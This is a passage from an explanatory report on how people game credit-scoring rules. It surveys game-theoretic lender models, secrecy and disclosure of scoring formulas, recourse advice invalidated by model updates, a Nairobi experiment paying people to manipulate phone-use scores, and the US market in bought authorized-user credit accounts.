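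### Lenders that copy each other's cut-offs

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, replaced the single lender with a population of competing ones. They used evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads if it pays better than average. Good applicants in their model would repay anyway, and bad applicants would repay only if they first improved. The lenders differ in their cut-offs:

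| Lender | Good, does nothing | Good, makes extra effort | Bad, does nothing | Bad, fakes | Bad, improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Moderate | accepts | accepts | refuses | accepts | accepts |
| Strict | refuses | accepts | refuses | refuses | refuses |

Couto and colleagues dropped lenient lenders from the analysis because they never do better than moderate ones and sometimes do worse. They also left out bad applicants who do nothing, after checking that this did not affect the conclusions. In the main version, a repaid loan earns the lender 10 and a default costs it 50. Getting a loan is worth 50 to an applicant, real improvement or extra effort costs 5, and faking costs 1.

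With equal numbers of good and bad applicants, every starting mix tested led to the same result. All lenders became strict, all good applicants made the extra effort, and all bad applicants faked and got nothing. Every lending decision was then correct, but proving that they were good lowered every good applicant's payoff by 5.

A second resting point has moderate lenders, good applicants who do nothing and bad applicants who fake successfully. A moderate lender needs more than five good customers to cover the loss on each faker, so this outcome is stable only if more than five-sixths (83 percent) of applicants are good. It is good for both kinds of applicant but bad for lenders. When moderate lenders could detect every fake, 96 percent of starting mixes led instead to moderate lenders, good applicants who did nothing and bad applicants who really improved.

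Perfect detection is unlikely, so Couto and colleagues tried recourse, which is advice to rejected applicants on what to change to be accepted. Strict lenders now told bad applicants how to improve and accepted those who did. Starting from an even mix of strategies, about 65 percent of lenders ended up strict. All bad applicants improved, but good ones still had to make the extra effort.

Cycles appeared when most lenders started out moderate and most bad applicants started out improving. Compared with improving, faking saves a bad applicant 4 but loses a loan worth 50 if the lender is strict, so it is worthwhile only while fewer than 8 percent of lenders are strict. As faking spreads, moderate lenders lose money. Once more than 20 percent of bad applicants fake, strict lenders do better and their numbers grow, and bad applicants go back to improving. But strict lenders also turn away good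 applicants, who have by then stopped making extra effort, so moderate lenders recover and faking becomes worthwhile again. An applicant who learned to fake while most lenders were moderate may find that it fails a little later. On average, good applicants are still better off in this cycle than when all of them must make the extra effort.

Unexpectedly, faster updating by lenders made successful faking a more likely outcome. In a version with 85 percent good applicants and a gain of 20 per repaid loan, 30 percent of starting mixes led to the moderate outcome with successful faking when lenders adjusted as fast as applicants. When lenders adjusted five times faster, 52 percent did. The equations suggest a reason. Strict lenders at first lose good applicants who have not yet made any extra effort. Fast lenders relax their cut-offs before those applicants adapt. If lenders update slowly, the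 applicants have time to adapt, and being strict then no longer loses any good customers.

In Couto and colleagues' model, faster updating let unqualified applicants game successfully more often, although it also spared good applicants the extra cost. The lenders in this model change only their cut-offs, so the result may not carry over to lenders that re-estimate weights. Earlier work by Zrnic and others (2021), with a single decision-maker, found that faster updating reduced the risk for both sides. Couto and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that competition among lenders may explain the difference.

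The 2025 model has infinitely many lenders, but real markets may have only a handful. In *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2026) compared markets with 100 and 10 lenders, each with 300 players in total. With 100 lenders and perfect detection of fakes, the market spent almost all its time in the good state, where lenders are moderate and applicants improve honestly. With 10, it spent about 14 percent of its time in the bad state, where lenders are strict and good applicants make needless efforts. A switch by one lender can spread by chance through a group of ten much more easily than through a hundred, and once all the lenders are strict, applicants have to adapt. But fewer lenders also means fewer experiments with new cut-offs, and adding lenders did not always help. When fakes could get through and 80 percent of applicants were good,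 the bad state was most common with about 30 lenders.

### Promotion and relegation between credit levels

Repeated dealings can also make honesty easier. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) describes a series of credit products, each with a higher cut-off and a larger reward than the last. A borrower who meets the next cut-off moves up a level, one who falls below the current cut-off moves down, and anyone in between stays at the same level.

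Real improvement partly lasts into the next period, while gaming has to start again from nothing. If a fraction *k* of an improvement survives and the borrower values the next period at a fraction *d* of the present one, improvement with a price of *c* per unit really costs

(1 − *dk*)*c*

because it reduces what the borrower must do later. Let *d* and *k* both be 0.8. Improvement at 0.80 per unit then has a real cost of about 0.29, which is well below gaming at 0.70, although in a one-off decision gaming would be cheaper. If improvement costs 1.50 and gaming 0.40, the real cost of improvement is 0.54, and no set of cut-offs can make the borrower choose it.

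Huang and colleagues simulated the ladder with starting positions from the distribution of FICO scores and assumed everything else, including the costs. With the first pair of prices, the best design had six levels and produced no gaming. But a lender that overestimated by 10 percent how much improvement lasts set the cut-offs so high that by the end everyone gamed, and it lost 82 percent of the value it was trying to maximize. A lender that underestimated by the same amount lost less than 1 percent.

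In another simulation, the borrower reached the top level mainly by gaming. For several periods the borrower kept slipping back and gaming the way up again, because stopping meant losing the higher reward. The model assumes that higher levels also build real ability, which eventually made honest improvement worthwhile. Without that assumption, the borrower might have gone on gaming indefinitely.

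### Secrecy as a defence

If updates bring only a temporary advantage, a lender might prefer to hide the rule, but people can still learn about it from one another's results. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when people game a rule they have partly guessed. They cite a German project that collected people's credit data to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit-scoring company.

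In the example of the school that counts books, a small error in guessing a secret cut-off can shut out many deserving families. Suppose the cut-off is 80 and families, who will still buy up to 30 books, guess 75. Deserving families with 50 to 74 books buy enough to reach 75 and those with 75 to 79 buy nothing, so the school rejects every deserving family that started with fewer than 80. If families guess 85 instead, those with 50 to 54 books give up, and many others buy more than they need.

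Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the score-keeper's error rate when people respond to their guess at the scoring rule, minus its error rate when they know the rule. They estimated it with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site. When each simulated applicant had seen only a few other people's results, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 results, it still added about 4 points. Prosper's records also show who knows whom, and applicants who learned only from their contacts did badly if they had few contacts or if most of their contacts had been refused. One simulated applicant qualified for a loan but guessed the rule wrongly, changed their features and was refused. This is a trap in the strict sense, since the applicant would have got the loan if gaming had been impossible.

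The test treated Prosper's own risk grades as the truth, so it does not show how many of these applicants would have repaid. The price of opacity can also be negative. If the school had left its cut-off at 50 without allowing for gaming, a family with 30 books that guessed 45 would have bought 15 and failed to get in, which is what the school wants. Secrecy does the most harm to a score-keeper that has already raised its cut-off to allow for well-informed gaming.

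Later work finds that secrecy may help for a while. In simulations on credit and housing data, *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) let applicants share their results, 5 percent of which were wrong. A fixed hidden rule lost its advantage within 100 shared results. If the lender instead drew its rule at random from a set, applicants could not work out which rule they would face, even if they knew everything about the set. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) covers rules that keep changing, where people respond to a weighted average of past versions. Hiding the current version can raise the guaranteed limit on the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor that grows as people put more weight on old versions. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that secrecy usually leads to more mistakes.

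A score-keeper can also reveal part of the rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) models a firm that must disclose some information and tells people a range of possible rules, one of which will apply. The firm chooses both the range and the rule to make its own decisions as accurate as possible, which may not benefit the people it scores. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a study of ride-hailing, cites a similar finding by Wang and others (2023) that full disclosure often benefits the firm but not necessarily its users.

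Banks often have a legal duty to explain their decisions, so they may not be able to keep their models completely secret. Barsotti, Koçer and Santos (2022), in *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification*, simulated a bank that gives rejected applicants more or less precise explanations. Precise explanations reduced accuracy less when the bank was good at detecting fakes and when applicants copied one another's behavior. But the chance of detection in this model depends on how much an applicant fakes, so the bank never accuses an honest applicant.

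### Advice that an update invalidates

Explanations often come with advice, and an update can invalidate that advice. Suppose an applicant scores 600 and the cut-off is 620. The lender recommends raising one feature by 10 units, each worth 2 points. The applicant does so, but before they reapply, an update halves the weight to 1 point per unit. The change now adds only 10 points, so the lender refuses the applicant at 610.

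To qualify after the update, the applicant would have needed to raise the feature by 20 units, twice the recommended change, assuming the rest of the score stayed the same. If the weight had fallen to a quarter of its old value, they would have needed 40 units, and if it had fallen to zero, no increase would have been enough. But without an update, 20 units would have taken the applicant to 640, and half the effort would have been unnecessary.

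Advice to rejected applicants can stop working when lenders correct their data or when populations differ over time or between places. Rawal and others showed this in 2020, according to *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* by König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025). Researchers responded with methods for giving advice that still works under a range of possible models. König and colleagues point out that the advice itself can cause the model to change. If an employer that scores programmers on their open-source contributions advises rejected applicants to contribute more, and many of them use tools that contribute automatically, the next model will learn to ignore contributions.

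One study compared three ways of choosing advice. The first recommends the smallest change in features that would get the applicant accepted. The second recommends the easiest action that would get the applicant accepted, allowing for the effects of one feature on another. The third recommends the easiest action that would probably make the applicant qualified. In a test based on college admissions data, simulated applicants followed the advice and the college then retrained its model partly on their new records. Acceptance fell by nearly 80 percent among applicants who had followed either of the first two kinds of advice. The third kind remained effective in every setting tested, including several with artificial data.

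In theory, even advice to improve can fail. In one of König and colleagues' examples, 55 percent of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the employer accepts anyone at least 50 percent likely to be qualified. Rejected applicants then get degrees, which improve their chances of being qualified, but only about 18 percent of them become qualified. If these newcomers supply a fifth of the data for the next model, the share of qualified people among all degree-holders with the same record drops to about 43 percent. The employer then rejects the whole group, including people who already had degrees and needed no advice.

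Lenders should recommend only changes that make repayment more likely, such as lasting cuts in debt. Identifying those changes again requires knowing what causes repayment. König and colleagues studied only one update, so their results do not show how long good advice lasts.

### What data would test these models

All these results come from proofs and simulations. Where the researchers used real records for people's starting features or past outcomes, they still specified how people respond. A direct test would need the dates and weights of a lender's successive models, linked to the same borrowers' features before and after each update and to their later repayment. If gaming drives the oscillation that performative prediction allows, the weights on easily gamed features should swing more between versions than the weights on features that are hard to change.

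To test the effect of updating speed, researchers could compare how many fakers are accepted by lenders that update at different rates. This comparison could mislead, because fraud may itself cause lenders to update more often. Updates whose dates are set by a regulator, as in the American mortgage market, would give more reliable evidence. To test the effect of secrecy, a lender could tell a random half of its applicants how the score works, then compare what the two groups change and whether they repay.

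Expired advice would be the easiest to study. A lender that kept a record of its recommendations could score each returning applicant under both the old model and the new one. Applicants who pass under the old model and fail under the new one did what the lender asked and were rejected because the model changed. To find out whether they had become more likely to repay, the lender would have to approve some of them anyway and see whether they did.

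## A field experiment in Kenya that paid people to game a score

The models described so far rely on assumptions about how much people will change a feature when a score rewards it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured this among smartphone owners in Nairobi in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). They paid participants according to how they used their phones, estimated how hard it was for them to game each feature, and built a scoring rule that took this difficulty into account. They then tested it against a standard rule, hiding the formula from some participants and disclosing it to others. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2026.

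The experiment imitated digital credit, in which lenders make small loans by phone and score applicants on how they use their phones. Around that time, about 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding, and lenders were already complaining that some borrowers had worked out their scoring formulas. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so their scores predicted personal characteristics such as income, and people with higher scores received larger cash rewards.

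### The app and the weekly challenges

The 1,557 participants were adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi. Each installed an app called Smart Sensing, which recorded behavior such as when they called or texted, which apps they used and when they charged the phone. The researchers turned these records into more than 1,000 features. Every Wednesday the app offered a new challenge, which ran until the following Tuesday, and participants received the money by mobile payment a day later.

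In control weeks, participants earned a fixed sum however they used their phones, which showed their behavior without an incentive. Simple challenges rewarded one feature of phone use, such as paying 12 shillings for every incoming call. A computer chose the feature and the rate at random, and a few challenges deducted money instead. Complex challenges, which began in November 2019, worked more like a lender's score. A typical one offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that the participant was a high earner.

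A challenge paid at least 50 shillings and at most 1,000, or about $10, according to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). The maximum was 250 shillings until late October 2019, so the 1,000-shilling limit applied to all the complex challenges. Average payouts of $3 to $4 were close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya, about $4.80.

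For each complex challenge, the researchers randomly assigned the characteristic to be guessed, whether the rule was standard or manipulation-aware, and whether the participant could see the formula. Participants who couldn't see the formula learned only the characteristic and the reward. The others also saw the formula in words and a calculator with sliders. One disclosed rule for income paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Participants who had seen a formula for a characteristic were never later assigned a hidden formula for the same characteristic.

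The characteristics came from a survey at enrolment or from phone use in the participant's first week, so participants could not change them later. Any change in phone use that raised the score was therefore gaming rather than improvement.

### What it costs to fake a text or a call

The researchers assumed that each further change in a feature is harder than the last, so that the total cost rises with the square of the change. If *x*₀ is a person's natural behavior, β the weight on the feature in shillings, *c* its manipulation cost and γ the person's gaming ability, the person chooses *x* to maximize

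β*x* − *c*(*x* − *x*₀)² / 2γ

They stop when one more text or call would cost as much as it earns, which gives

*x* = *x*₀ + γβ/*c*

A person's observed behavior equals their natural behavior plus their ability times the weight divided by the manipulation cost. This equation has the same form as Frankel and Kartik's, but here the researchers estimated the cost from what people did.

The estimated cost is 0.035 for a text sent and 0.48 for a call made. If someone with a γ of 1 naturally sends 40 texts and makes 40 calls a week, a reward of 1 shilling per text would lead them to send 40 + 1/0.035, or about 69. The same reward per call would lead them to make only 40 + 1/0.48, or about 42. The extra texts would earn about 29 shillings, but the airtime and bother of sending them would offset half of that.

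Someone with twice the gaming ability would send about 97 texts and make 44 calls, so two people with identical habits would differ by 29 texts but only 2 calls. Rewarding texts therefore adds much more noise to the data than rewarding calls.

People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as people at the 10th. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it only about 9 percent easier than the rest, so most of the variation came from traits the researchers had not recorded.

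Features that depend on other people were usually harder to change. Receiving a call had a cost of 1.11, more than twice that of making one, and receiving texts from one more person had a cost of 6.04. Averages were harder still, although their costs are not directly comparable with those of counts, because a second of average call length and a single text are different units. Rewarding one feature sometimes changed another. For example, participants paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them.

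The equation fits the experiment reasonably well. Responses grew roughly in proportion to the reward, as squared costs imply, but participants seemed to react less to deductions than to bonuses. Individual estimates could be imprecise. In a simple regression, for example, a reward of 1 shilling per text produced 24.5 more texts, with a standard error of 16.

A lender might save money by asking people to guess these costs instead of measuring them. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The correlation between the guessed and measured costs was only 0.30. In a simulation for income, a rule built on the guesses still reduced error by about four-fifths as much as one built on the measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses did not help.

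### How the aware rule used the costs

The standard rule came from Lasso, the method mentioned earlier that can set some weights to zero. It picked the weights that best fitted behavior in the control weeks. The aware rule picked the weights that would fit best after people had responded to them. For one feature, leaving out the Lasso penalty, it minimized the average of

(*y* − α − β(*x*₀ + γβ/*c*))²

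where *y* is the payment the person should get and α is a constant. The weight β appears twice because raising it changes both the score and the behavior being scored. Both rules could use at most three features, so that participants could read them on a small screen.

The rules for income show the difference. Weights are in shillings per text or call:

| Feature | Manipulation cost | Standard weight | Aware weight |
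|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

The aware rule cut the weight on texts sent by 73 percent and the weight on calls by only 13 percent. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

The behavioral equation predicts that a participant with a γ of 1 who saw the standard formula would send 11 fewer texts and make about one more call. These changes, together with a small change in texts received, would earn them roughly 5 extra shillings, compared with about 1 under the aware rule. A typical payment was over 300 shillings, so the income challenge gave most people little reason to game. Participants who saw a formula for income sent fewer texts and made more calls on average, but neither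 change was statistically significant.

A simpler defence is to drop every feature that people can easily manipulate. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that this made rules harder to game, but it also removed useful information and sometimes left no feature predictive enough to use.

### What disclosure did to accuracy

The researchers measured accuracy by the gap between what a participant received and what they should have received given their true characteristic. They squared the gaps, averaged them and took the square root. Averaged over all the characteristics, the errors were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

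| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 (0.08) | $4.64 (0.17) |
| Aware | $3.71 (0.07) | $4.13 (0.13) |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Moving from a hidden standard rule to a disclosed aware rule raised the error by 9.3 percent (standard error 4.2 points). The aware rule thus removed 59 percent of the error that disclosure added, give or take 18.7 points. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) put the 9.3 percent increase at about 8 percent in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an early draft of the study.

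Both percentages are measured against the hidden standard rule, which is the right comparison for a lender that keeps a standard model secret and is thinking of publishing a better one. If the lender already had a hidden aware rule, disclosing it would raise the error from $3.71 to $4.13, or about 11 percent.

Among participants who could see the formula, the aware rule's error was 11 percent lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021). The aware rule also did better for income alone, but chance could easily explain that gap because there were only 90 and 74 weekly observations under the two rules.

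The choice of characteristics probably favored the aware rule. According to the appendix, the researchers preferred those where the two rules differed noticeably, which was not a criterion in their original plan. They acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to manipulation. A lender whose best features are already hard to change would gain less from the aware rule.

Some participants had also practised, because the researchers had paid them during the training weeks to change features that later appeared in a formula. Without these observations, the aware rule still had a lower error than the standard rule under disclosure, $4.11 against $4.68. But the hidden standard rule had an error of $5.12, so in this smaller sample disclosure did not appear to make the standard rule worse. The $5.12 figure has a standard error of $0.45, which is too large for it to overturn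 the main result. Still, the evidence that the aware rule does better is stronger than the evidence for exactly how much disclosure increases the standard rule's error.

The scores were also weak before anyone gamed them, since phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income or intelligence. In the intelligence challenge, a perfect rule would have paid 1,000 shillings to people above the median and nothing to everyone else. Guessing 500 for everybody would give an error of $5.00, and the researchers expected the standard rule to have an error of $4.97 if nobody gamed it, so there was little accuracy for gaming to reduce. The overall result also covers characteristics such as the number of texts sent in the first week, which phone records presumably predict much better.

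The model of gaming was more useful for designing a rule than for predicting how much damage gaming would do. It predicted that moving to a disclosed aware rule would reduce performance by 9.8 percent, close to the actual 9.3. For the disclosed standard rule, it predicted an error of $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that their method works by avoiding weights that encourage heavy gaming, even when its estimate of the amount of gaming is wrong.

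### The case against secrecy and retraining

Both hidden rules had lower errors than either disclosed one in this experiment, so secrecy worked, at least for a week at a time. When participants could see the formula, 75 percent of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction it rewarded. When they knew only the characteristic, 38.5 percent did, so people who were guessing moved the wrong way more often than not. Ghalme and colleagues had to simulate applicants who misjudge a hidden rule, while the Nairobi participants misjudged one with real money at stake, although most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

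Björkegren and colleagues nevertheless argue against relying on secrecy. People may still discover the rule, and losses can then come suddenly and at a bad time. Secrecy also conflicts with the public demand for explanations, which European data protection law partly recognizes. The experiment could not test whether a rule would stay secret, because participants usually faced a different challenge each week, so they had little chance to learn it by trial and error.

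They object that retraining may never settle on a rule, or may settle on a poor one. In their simulation, half the people find gaming ten times as easy as the rest, and the weights swing as they did in Frankel and Kartik's model when gaming was easy. The most predictive feature, which is also the easiest to manipulate, gets a weight of 3.01 in the first model, about zero in the second and 3.01 again in the third.

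On their own training data, the first model has an average squared error of 0.25 and the second has 1.9. Once people respond, the errors rise to about 4,200 and 1,500. After a thousand rounds, the weights are still fluctuating. The aware rule has an error of about 7 both on its training data and in use, so it looks worse than the standard models before people respond but does far better afterwards. The researchers chose these numbers to show a case where gaming does great harm.

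In a second simulation, which used the costs measured in Nairobi, retraining did much better and came close to the aware rule after about four rounds. With further rounds it did slightly worse for income, and for intelligence it eventually did worse than never retraining. The evidence against retraining comes from simulated responses, because the experiment never gave participants a rule that had been retrained on gamed data.

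A lender that quickly gets reliable repayment data might reasonably retrain its model a few times and stop when retraining no longer improves it. A model that anticipates gaming has a clearer advantage when updates are slow or costly, when the rule must be public, or when a product is so new that nobody has gamed it yet.

### From phone rewards to loans

Participants who gamed the app got a small reward and owed nothing, whereas a borrower who games a lender takes on a debt and may default on it. The experiment recorded no repayments, so the errors in dollars show how well the rules guessed fixed characteristics and cannot be converted into loan losses. The rewards also rose smoothly with the score, but many lenders refuse everyone below a cut-off. People just below a cut-off might put much more effort into gaming the score than the equation predicts.

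Larger stakes do seem to provoke gaming elsewhere. In their 2020 draft, Björkegren and colleagues cite two examples from public benefits. In a nationwide experiment in Indonesia, Banerjee and others (2018) found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning them by 16 percent in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials as well as applicants had the chance to game the formula that decided who qualified for a program. Camacho and Conover (2011) found that after the officials learned the formula, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

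The Nairobi study provides little evidence on whether gaming left the participants better or worse off. When the rules were disclosed, participants received an average of $3.54 under the aware rule and $3.96 under the standard rule, but the researchers did not report what was left after the cost of gaming. All the rules were simple sums of at most three features, and the participants were fairly similar smartphone owners from one city.

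The formula often changed from week to week, but these changes could not hurt participants the way a model update can. The app announced each new challenge, and texts sent for an old reward did not count against anyone later.

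## Credit records in the United States

American borrowers have gamed credit scores to get mortgages and credit cards, whereas the participants in Nairobi gamed a score for a few dollars. The best-documented American case is piggybacking, which grew out of a rule meant to help married women.

### How a rule for spouses created a market

The Federal Reserve issued Regulation B in 1975 to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The Fed cited complaints from women who could not get credit because lenders had reported the accounts they shared with their husbands under the husband's name alone. The regulation covers authorized users, who may use someone else's card account without being liable for the debt. If the authorized user is the account holder's spouse, the card issuer must report the account for both spouses. A lender that later assesses the authorized user must consider the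 account's history if it is available.

*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a Federal Reserve study, explains how the rule came to benefit strangers. Card issuers generally reported all authorized users without marking which ones were spouses. Model builders could not distinguish spouses from strangers who had paid to be added, so FICO traditionally gave authorized-user accounts the same weight as a person's own. The account's full history also appeared in the new user's file, so someone added to a 15-year-old account could acquire 15 years of on-time payments at once.

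Companies began to sell places on such accounts. Avery and colleagues date these companies to 2007, but a credit-repair executive told American Banker that year that they had appeared over the previous five years. According to press reports that Avery and colleagues collected, a buyer paid $1,000 to $2,000 and an account holder could earn about $200 a month. American Banker reported prices of up to $5,000. The buyer received neither a card nor the account number, so the purchase could only change the buyer's credit file. The Federal Trade Commission had not acted against these companies by 2010, and lawsuits against sellers of credit boosts came later.

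### FICO's plan and its reversal

In 2007 FICO, then called Fair Isaac, announced that its next model, FICO 08, would ignore authorized-user accounts. It said major lenders had raised concerns about the sellers. Some sellers' websites stopped working before any lender had adopted the new model, so the announcement alone may have shrunk the market.

The plan would also have affected tens of millions of people who had not paid to become authorized users. A FICO spokesperson told American Banker that about 75 percent of the 165 million Americans with credit reports would see no effect, which leaves about 41 million who would. John Ulzheimer, a former FICO manager then working for Credit.com, put the number at 65 to 70 million and thought that 2 to 2.5 million people could lose their scores. FICO expected most changes to be modest. Some scores would rise, because authorized users would no longer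 inherit the account holder's late payments.

The spokesperson acknowledged that account holders' children might find it harder to establish credit. Ulzheimer also worried about divorced women who had relied on their husbands' cards and might have applied for their own if they had known that the shared history would stop counting. These women had built their credit in a way that the old model rewarded, without misleading lenders.

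In 2008, FICO dropped its plan to exclude authorized-user accounts from FICO 08. Several banks had told the company that they used its score to meet their legal duty to consider a spouse's accounts and would not adopt a version that left those accounts out, according to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*. FICO 08 would count authorized-user accounts, but they would raise a score by much less than before. Tom Quinn, the FICO vice president in charge of scoring, told the trade journalist Mellor that both regulators and lenders had asked for the change.

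FICO's press release, *Fair Isaac Innovation Will Restore Authorized User Accounts*, announced a patent-pending technique that would reduce the effect of tampering while letting spouses and other genuine users benefit. Quinn acknowledged to American Banker that some abuse would remain possible because nobody could know whether an authorized user was a relative or a stranger. Quinn also said the change would limit how much genuine users could raise their scores. FICO estimated that there were up to 50 million such users.

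Not everyone agreed that the law required this. VantageScore had ignored authorized users since its launch in 2006, and its chief executive said that lenders using it also complied with the law. FICO's customers evidently did not want to risk relying on that view.

FICO's solution resembles Frankel and Kartik's recommendation to put less weight on a feature that some people can game more easily than others. FICO has not published the new weight, so outsiders can't tell whether FICO set it lower than its data supported.

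### What a bought account was worth

The trade press reported that joining a better-run account could add as much as 400 points under FICO's older models. Avery and colleagues provide a better guide to the usual gain. They used about 300,000 credit files that TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, drew at random in June 2003 and updated at the end of 2004. Their main analysis covers the 232,467 files with enough information to score. More than a third of these already contained at least one authorized-user account.

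They did not have access to the commercial models, so they used one that Federal Reserve staff had built by imitating the industry's methods. Its scores run from 0 to 100 and give a person's rank in the population, so a score of 25 means a quarter of people score the same or lower. One point corresponds to roughly five points on the FICO scale.

Avery and colleagues added an imaginary account to every file and recomputed the score. The account was 16 years old, with a $15,000 limit, a balance of $1 and no late payments. Its age and limit were at the 90th percentile of real accounts, because the researchers wanted a reasonable upper bound on what a buyer could gain.

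| Borrowers | Average score before | Average gain | Gain in FICO points (rough) | Subprime borrowers who became near-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.0 | 6.9 | 35 | 27.2% |
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 112 | 41.0% |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 44.6 | 19.4 | 97 | 46.8% |
| More than ten accounts of their own | 53.7 | 3.5 | 17 | 18.6% |
| Two or more late payments in two years | 11.3 | 5.8 | 29 | 7.9% |

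Subprime borrowers have the lowest scores and pay the most for credit, if they can get it. Near-prime is the next band up. The account would have moved about 15,000 of the roughly 56,000 subprime borrowers in the sample into near-prime, and about a third of near-prime borrowers into prime.

The account helped people with little credit history the most and those with a bad history much less. The sellers advertised to people with poor credit, but among subprime borrowers with two or more recent late payments, 92 percent stayed subprime even with this nearly ideal account. Many of these customers may have paid a four-figure fee without reaching a better score band.

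In a few cases, buying an account lowers a person's score immediately, even though the model has not changed. The Federal Reserve model scores people with two or fewer accounts separately from everyone else. An extra account can move them into a group with its own formula, in which an old unpaid bill may lower the score more. About 7 percent of people with two or fewer accounts of their own lost more than 2.5 points this way, equivalent to more than about 12 FICO points. Commercial models divide people into more groups (VantageScore used 12), so Avery and colleagues suspect that such losses are more common in practice.

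The study measures how much a bought account could raise a score, but it cannot show how many people bought one or whether the buyers repaid. Avery and colleagues considered buyers difficult or impossible to identify in credit files, and Quinn said FICO had no data on how common the practice was. The rating agency Fitch found authorized-user accounts in the files of borrowers with high FICO scores who had defaulted on mortgages. But more than a third of all scoreable files had such accounts, and a sample of defaulters cannot show that these accounts made default more likely.

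### Dropping the accounts altogether

Avery and colleagues also tested FICO's first proposal by rebuilding the model without any authorized-user accounts and comparing its predictions with those of the original model. Their main measure was the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the share of bad accounts and the share of good accounts that fall below the same score. For example, if 77 percent of bad accounts and 20 percent of good ones fall below a score of 40, and no other score gives a larger gap, the KS is 57.

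The KS fell from 57.1 to 57.0, and the average authorized user lost only 0.3 points. A lender could conclude from these figures that dropping the accounts would do almost no harm and would end the trade in them.

The effect was larger for authorized users with two or fewer accounts of their own, who lost 5.2 points on average, or about 26 FICO points. Within this group, 37 percent lost more than 7.5 points and 21 percent gained more than 7.5, so the change altered how people ranked against each other as well as lowering their average score. Authorized users whose own oldest account was under two years old lost 4.4 points on average.

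Without the shared accounts, the KS fell from 42.7 to 40.2 for people with two or fewer accounts of their own. The shared accounts had therefore helped predict who in this group would repay, probably because many belonged to spouses or parents whose finances were linked to the user's. Dropping the accounts would have made scores less accurate for the people lenders knew least about.

Regulation B was written to help married women, and 54 percent of them were authorized users, compared with 43 percent of married men. But married women had as many accounts of their own as married men did, about 16.7 on average, and rebuilding the model lowered the scores of those who were authorized users by less than a third of a point. By 2003, a complete ban would mainly have hurt people with short or thin files, whatever their sex.

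Avery and colleagues tested a complete ban, not the reduced weight that FICO finally chose. A reduced weight should harm genuine users less than a ban but still give buyers some benefit. The files date from 2003, when the trade was new or had not yet begun, so they show how well genuine shared accounts predicted repayment. Shared accounts might have been less useful to a model retrained on files from 2007.

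### Old and new models side by side

The change from older models to FICO 08 was gradual. FICO supplied the formula to the credit bureaus, each bureau decided when to offer it, and each lender then decided when to switch. A TransUnion director told American Banker that this last step could take years.

The change took longer to reach the mortgage market. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had relied on Classic FICO for nearly 20 years when the housing regulator FHFA approved two newer models in October 2022, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Classic FICO must therefore predate FICO 08, so the lower weight on authorized-user accounts did not apply to the score these companies required. A bought account could do little for a credit card application and still count fully toward the score used for a mortgage, although the mortgage lender could see the account on the report and ask about it.

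The overlap also affects who loses from an update. Suppose someone pays $1,500 for a place on an account, and this lowers the rate they get on a $200,000 fixed-rate mortgage by a quarter of a point. They save about $500 in the first year and recover the fee in roughly three years. If the model changes later, their rate stays the same. Another buyer who pays the same fee but applies to a lender that has already switched may gain almost nothing. The formal models with a single lender omit this difference because everyone in them faces the new rule at once.

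FICO reduced the reward for shared accounts, but nothing in the record suggests that it began to deduct points for them, so neither buyer is in the trap from example 3, where an old account becomes a bad sign. The documented losses are wasted fees for buyers and smaller gains for genuine users. Credit files do not mark bought places, so researchers cannot follow the buyers through the update and total their gains and losses.

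### Which models mortgage lenders use now

As of December 2026, a lender selling a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac may use either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0. FICO 10T is approved but not yet in use for these loans. The regulator first planned the switch to the two new scores for early 2024, then for late 2025, according to HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast*. It has since dropped the requirement to deliver both with every loan and will let lenders choose between them.

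Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*, describes how quickly VantageScore 4.0 has spread. A pilot with 50 lenders began on May 1, 2026, and FHFA opened the score to all lenders on September 4. That month, 37 percent of conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software included a VantageScore 4.0, though some of those may also have included a Classic FICO score. During the pilot, lenders used VantageScore for just over 9 percent of the mortgages that the two companies packaged into securities.

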